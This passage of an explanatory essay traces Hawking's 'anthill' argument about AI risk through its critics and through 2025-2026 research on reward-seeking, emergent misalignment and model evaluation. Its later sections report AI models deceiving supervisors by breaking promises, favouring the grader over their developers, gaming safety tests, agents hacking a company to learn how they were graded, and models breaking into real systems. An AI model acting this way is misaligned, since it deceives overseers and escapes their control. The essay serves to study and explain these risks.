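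Stuart Russell and Tegmark replied before the vote had closed, in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites* (2015). They pointed out that thousands of AI researchers had signed the two open letters, and that by ITIF's standard Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener were Luddites too. They said the aim was to keep AI beneficial so that research could continue. On weapons, they compared the signatories to the biologists and chemists who had supported bans on biological and chemical weapons without harming their own fields. ITIF had also declared it beyond debate that superhuman AI was "a long, long way off". Russell and Tegmark answered that researchers' estimates in surveys ranged from fairly soon to never, and that the hardest safety questions might take decades to answer.

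They had a stronger argument than Atkinson about funding. Investment in AI had grown during the two years in which the warnings became prominent, and OpenAI had just started with a promised billion dollars, some of it from Musk. They also suggested that the greater threat to funding was an accident that destroyed public confidence, such as the stock market's "Flash Crash". But they didn't address Atkinson's fair point about tone. Their reply defended AI researchers making technical arguments and didn't mention Hawking, who was not an AI researcher and whose best-known sentence on the subject was about the end of the human race.

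Some journalists and computing professionals sided with them. Gizmodo Australia's writer could see the sense in most of the other nominations but was "a bit perturbed" by that one, and ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those "Luddite" Awards* called the awards dumb. In the Independent, *'Artificial intelligence alarmists' like Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking* (Bolton, 2016) wrongly stated that ITIF had not directly named the two men as nominees. It also treated the prize as a response to the letter on autonomous weapons, which it described as a warning about a superintelligence that "turned" on its creators.

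### The anthill after 2015

Tegmark continued to use the passage in *Life 3.0* (2017), a popular book about the future of AI. He recalls rolling his eyes at a Daily Mail headline in which Hawking warned that the rise of robots might be disastrous for mankind. He wrote that such articles summarise the scenario his AI colleagues *don't* worry about, in which robots become conscious or evil and rise up. He then gave the example of the dam and the ants in his own voice, beginning "The real worry isn't malevolence, but competence". A later passage from the book, which Quotewise reproduces, is even closer to Hawking's answer but uses "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) instead of "AI".

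The book adds a reply to people who doubt that machines can have goals at all. A heat-seeking missile has a goal in the only sense that matters to whoever it is chasing, Tegmark argued, whether or not it experiences anything. (It also gives 2055 as the median guess in the Puerto Rico poll, ten years later than the figure on his institute's website.)

In his 2018 talk *How to get empowered, not overpowered, by AI*, Tegmark replaced the ants with the West African black rhino, which people drove to extinction without being "evil rhinoceros haters". The new example has the advantage of being real. It also moves the argument slightly closer to Omohundro's point about resources, because poachers killed the rhinos for their horns, whereas the ants die because they are in the way. Unlike the ants, the rhinos also had human defenders, but they were too few or did not care enough to save them. Tegmark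 (2023) still attributed the threat to incompatible goals rather than malice.

After Hawking died in March 2018, the headlines about capitalism came back. Boing Boing presented the answer about jobs, by then two and a half years old, as his last message to a public internet forum in *Stephen Hawking's final words to the internet* (2018), and named capitalism, not robots, as the problem in the headline. Business Insider did much the same in Rob Price's *Stephen Hawking's final Reddit post was an ominous warning*.

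That October his publisher released *Brief Answers to the Big Questions*, which colleagues and family had completed from his archive of essays and speeches. It repeats the anthill passage almost unchanged. An extract that Witkowski quotes in *Symbiotic AI* combines that passage with Hawking's line about the best or worst thing ever to happen to humanity, which came from his reply to a different person, the graduate.

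The book also warns that AI could in future "develop a will of its own" in conflict with ours, which fits badly with the anthill analogy. The competence argument doesn't require AI to have such a will, and readers who already imagined a rebellious robot could easily read the warning as describing one. Witkowski, who simulates communities of AI agents, objected to a different claim of Hawking's, that people would be unable to compete because biological evolution is slow. He argued that people also change through their tools and culture, which need not change more slowly than AI does.

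### Recycled warnings, 2023 to 2026

In recent years, news sites covering Hawking's views on AI have often chosen other quotations. On 1 May 2023 the New York Post ran a story on his warning about the end of the human race. The fact-checking site Snopes explained that the warning came from the BBC interview of 2014. In 2025, after AI-generated videos of Hawking had spread online, LADbible's *Stephen Hawking's warning about AI before he died* used the BBC sentence again, together with his fear that AI might "replace humans altogether". That phrase comes from an interview with WIRED, which Emily Price (2017) summarised for Fortune in *Stephen Hawking Sounds the Alarm on Artificial Intelligence*.

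Neither quotation distinguishes competence from malice or mentions goals, so readers are left to guess the machine's motive, as they were before the AMA. The BBC sentence is also short enough for a headline, unlike the anthill analogy, which takes a paragraph.

Headlines since then have been no more specific. In 2026 BGR's *This Was Stephen Hawking's Darkest Warning For Humanity* connected his fears for the species with the Doomsday Clock, a symbolic measure of how close humanity is to destroying itself. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists had set the clock to 85 seconds to midnight that January. Bored Panda's *Stephen Hawking Had Issued A Terrifying Warning About Unchecked AI* has a similar tone. The word "unchecked" does not appear in the BBC quotation or in his Reddit answers about AI, although Nokia and WIRED both used it in 2015 to describe what he feared.

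## Objections to the argument and evidence from AI systems, up to 2026

### Pinker on intelligence and motives

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker rejects as imaginary both the old fear that machines will want to rule us and Hawking's newer fear that they will harm us as a side effect. *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (Pinker, 2019) illustrates the newer fear with an AI whose goal is to maintain a dam's water level and which might flood a town, "not caring about the people who drowned".

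Pinker answers the old fear by arguing that intelligence is the ability to find new means to a goal, and that the goal comes from somewhere else. Humans want to dominate rivals and amass resources because natural selection is competitive, and a designed machine has no such history. "Being smart is not the same as wanting something," he writes. The biologist in the AMA had made much the same point, and Hawking had replied with Omohundro's argument about survival and resources. Pinker does not discuss that argument. His objection works against the prediction that a machine will crave power for its own sake, which Hawking wasn't making.

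Pinker calls the newer fear, that AI will do harm through competence rather than malice, self-refuting. He says it assumes people clever enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it. It also assumes an AI that can rewire brains but causes havoc through "elementary blunders of misunderstanding". He argues that intelligence includes working out what a speaker means and balancing conflicting goals, so engineers could not leave these abilities out by accident.

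Pinker is probably right that a very intelligent system would understand its instructions. But understanding what people want is different from wanting it, as his own remark about being smart implies. A con man, for example, understands his victim's wishes without sharing them. The AI at the dam may know that drowning a town would horrify its operators, but it will spare the town only if the town or the operators' wishes carry some weight in its decision. The ability to balance conflicting goals doesn't protect the town if the system has no goal that conflicts with flooding it.

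Pinker's point about testing is harder to answer. He notes that deaths from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 per cent since the early twentieth century because engineers and governments learned from accident statistics. He expects AI to improve in the same way, through gradual development and constant adjustment. This is a good reason for optimism if AI systems first fail in small, visible ways and behave the same in tests as elsewhere. Unlike an aircraft, however, an AI system that recognises a test may behave differently during it.

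### Grace on trading with ants

When somebody suggests that a powerful AI might trade with people instead of killing them, a common reply is that we don't trade with ants. Grace (2023) thinks this reply is wrong about ants. They could do plenty of useful work for us, but we can't tell them what we want or offer them something in return.

She backs this up with an estimate. A million ants eat about 2 kg of food a day, which costs around $3 in sugar, and she sets their pay at $5 to tempt them away from foraging. Meat ants take weeks to strip a carcass, so if a colony needs three weeks for a 1.5 kg bandicoot, a small marsupial, it moves about 70 g a day. She guesses that the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria weigh less than that, so the colony could clean the floor for about $5 a day, while human cleaners charge around $35 an hour.

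People and AI systems can talk to each other, so they would not face this obstacle to trade. Grace adds that even a creature without skills can offer to move out of the way if someone can warn it.

Her objection exposes a gap in the anthill argument. In the earlier invented example, the dam was worth 100 to its builder, or 99 with a detour, and the ants lost 5 if they were flooded. Suppose the ants could offer work worth 2 in return for the detour. The ants would lose 2 instead of 5, and the builder would end up with 101 instead of 100, so the builder would do better to accept even if it gave the ants' loss no weight.

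But if the best the ants can offer is worth only half a point, the builder floods the valley. Grace concedes that AI will probably be able to do everything people do eventually, and that we would then be less useful to it than talking ants could be to us. She doubts only that this must happen as soon as AI becomes very powerful. Horses can follow instructions, but farmers still replaced most of them with tractors. A deal also needs a way to hold the stronger side to it, and Hawking's ants couldn't stop the builder from taking their work and flooding them anyway.

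### Conitzer on aligning humans with ants

Hawking's remedy was to make sure that an AI's goals align with ours. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer doubts that this would be enough even if it worked. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, he supposes that ants had aligned humans with the ants' interests, and describes the results in seven imagined memoirs by the humans.

In the second memoir, killing an anteater gives humans deep satisfaction, and the ants end up worse off than if there were no humans at all. This desire sounds like a sensible one for ants to want humans to have, but the humans respond to it by farming anteaters across much of the land. They release the anteaters right beside the ant colonies and then spear them, because this gives the most satisfaction. Sometimes an anteater eats many ants first, which makes the humans sad, but on average the system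 works very well for the humans.

Yudkowsky's AI that fills the universe with smiley faces goes wrong in a similar way, but people can foresee that failure. The ants have no concept of a farm, so they couldn't have ruled one out in advance, and nobody could explain the farm to them afterwards.

Stricter rules have drawbacks too. In another memoir, the humans may take only actions that ants can recognise. When a fungus strikes, they steer infected ants away from the colony, but the rule forbids them to use an antifungal, and many colonies collapse.

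Conitzer deliberately leaves aside whether an AI would want to follow its instructions, and mostly leaves aside whether it would take them too literally. The problem he describes would remain even if both went well, but it depends on a gap in understanding as wide as the one between people and ants. He suspects that many alignment researchers have something weaker in mind, and he finds it more realistic to worry about an AI that is far better than us at some things, such as science or engineering, and worse at others. Such a system could still kill everyone, for example by releasing an organism. Hawking's argument may therefore need only an AI able to do enough damage, rather than a full superintelligence.

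### Models that side with their grader

Hawking was warning about future AI, not the machine learning of 2015, and researchers can now run experiments on systems much closer to the ones he had in mind.

Companies train language models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, an automated grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model may score well because it has learned to do what its developers want or because it has learned to do whatever the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, nobody can tell which from the model's behaviour.

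Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and articles. One copy learned that the grader liked one style of code and users liked another, and the other learned the reverse. The documents never described how an AI responded to these preferences. If each copy then writes in the style it was taught that the grader likes, the model is following the grader.

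They applied the method to four successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions increasingly favored the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Their choices changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader. The trend was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

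In another experiment, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could then finish its task only by using it. In the invented documents, either the grader or OpenAI's leadership valued honesty, and the other valued a finished task. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
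|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In one run, which the researchers chose as a vivid example, the late version recalled that the leadership treats any lie as a failure, even if the task gets done. It reasoned that the grader only runs tests on the code, called its own plan "explicit deception", and went ahead. This is a direct answer to Pinker, because the model understood what the leadership wanted and did something else. The run also shows no ill will towards the supervisor, since the promise was simply an obstacle, like the anthill in Hawking's example.

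The evidence comes from one training run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks, and the invented documents may have changed the models in ways the researchers did not intend. But similar behaviour has occurred outside such experiments. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find out how an evaluation was grading them. Other incidents look more like the software faults the teacher worried about. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four in which Claude models broke into real systems. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

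The results also weaken Pinker's argument about testing. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that is good at pleasing graders may do well on safety tests by pleasing the graders, and that training it on its failures may only teach it more about what graders reward.

### Hostile answers after narrow training

Grader-pleasing fits Hawking's claim that malice isn't the problem, but another line of research fits it less well. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't mention them. When the researchers asked the model about unrelated subjects, it sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, or gave malicious advice. They named this emergent misalignment. The effect disappeared when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a security class, so the bad code alone did not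 cause it.

Training a model on bad advice can have the same effect as training it on bad code. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), the small open model OLMo 3 7B initially gave acceptable answers to the test questions more than 95 per cent of the time. After training on wrong advice about cars, careers or education, it gave misaligned answers more than 40 per cent of the time. These were usually most common on questions about safety and harm, but they also appeared on questions about the model's worldview and everyday relationships.

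Another AI usually grades the answers. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), for instance, GPT-4o scores answers to 56 open-ended questions, and a coherent answer counts as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30 out of 100. Such a score measures how bad an answer is but reveals little about any motive behind it.

The effect is also inconsistent. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues call it "broad (yet uneven)" in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026). They found that a model's internal activity before the narrow training could help predict which questions it would later answer badly. In the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, training on insecure code produces the effect only in versions specialised for coding, according to *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026).

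This misalignment can be easy to reverse, or at least seem so. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that just 40 good examples sharply reduced misaligned answers in one model. But in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers gave 10,000 examples of good behaviour to a GPT-4o model that had been trained on insecure code. The model then passed the standard test almost perfectly, but it still gave many misaligned answers to two of the test's eight questions when the researchers added instructions that resembled its original coding task.

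It is doubtful that any of this amounts to malice, meaning a wish to harm others for its own sake. A model that talks about enslaving humans may be reproducing what villains say, and much of what the judges mark down is reckless advice. But the distinction would be little comfort if such a model controlled something important and acted as it talked, because it would behave like the builder in the dam example who gives the ants a weight below zero.

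This doesn't refute Hawking's reasoning, which shows only that disaster doesn't require malice. But his statement that the real risk "isn't malice" now looks too confident, because training can produce hostile behaviour that nobody asked for. The two kinds of failure may also be connected. Højmark and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which training that rewarded cheating on tasks also made models misaligned in other situations.

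### Coherent or erratic failures

Hawking's warning about competence assumes an AI that pursues a goal steadily enough to reach it. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) tested whether capable models, when they fail, are steadily pursuing a goal or behaving erratically.

They put the same question to a model at least 30 times and split its error into two parts. Bias is the error that stays the same from one attempt to the next, and variance is the scatter:

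error = bias² + variance

Hägele and colleagues use "error-incoherence" for the share of a model's average squared error that comes from variance rather than bias. Suppose the right answer is 0. A model that always outputs 3 has an average squared error of 9, all of it from bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model that outputs 3 half the time and −3 the other half has the same average squared error, but its average output is correct, so all of the error comes from variance and its error-incoherence is 1.

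The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more erratic their mistakes became. This held even when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer mistakes overall than smaller ones, and their remaining mistakes on easy questions were more consistent. On the hardest questions, their mistakes were at least as erratic as those of the smaller models, though that trend was noisy.

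Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards a target. As the networks grew, they improved faster at aiming for the right target than at moving steadily towards it. The researchers conclude that future AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. This is close to the teacher's view, which Hawking had passed over.

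Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Problem*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that a superintelligence is very likely to be goal-oriented and to have the wrong goals.

The hot mess results are good evidence about how the tested models fail, but they count for less against Hawking. A dam takes years of coordinated work, and a system too erratic to finish one is no danger to the valley. An AI that can complete such projects must have found some way to correct its own slips. Hägele and colleagues found that even a crude method works: averaging several answers reduced the variance in proportion to their number. (They note that this is often impractical in the real world, where an agent can't undo its actions and try again.)

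The tasks Hägele and colleagues used also had well-defined right answers, such as code that passes its tests, while Hawking worried about goals that people had specified badly. They make nearly the same argument as Hawking about such goals, saying that they would expect the error in the goal to dominate as models become more capable, because the other sources of error shrink.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

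In August 2026 Anthropic published its *Risk Report*, an assessment of the catastrophic risks from its own models. The report argues that severe misalignment running undetected through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October.

Writing for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. They based this view mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the company's safeguards or alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence. Their review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no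 redactions.

In Hawking's terms, METR's reviewers could not vouch for the models' goals, so they were reassured mostly by the models' limited competence. The models might not have cared about people, but they were not yet capable of the kind of harm he described.

That kind of safety will disappear if AI companies end the shortage, which they are working hard to do. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated AI research. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

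Better tests of present models would help, but they could not settle a claim about superintelligence. Anthropic acknowledges, as a limitation of its report, that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. Even if a model's goals never changed, its behavior could change as it became more capable. In the earlier example of the stolen computers, theft made sense only for a system that was good enough at not getting caught. A clumsy system with bad goals may therefore behave just like one with good goals until it is able to get away with the theft.

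Bad results are not decisive either, because the broken promises and hostile answers may come from flaws in particular training methods that developers could learn to avoid. But developers would need a reliable way to tell whether they had succeeded. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful AI might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game the alignment benchmarks.

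One can therefore think well of today's models and still fear their successors. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, evhub (2025) considers most current models "pretty well aligned" and says that if he had to choose between the considered wishes of Claude 3 Opus and those of an average human, he would probably pick Claude's. He is still very worried about future models.
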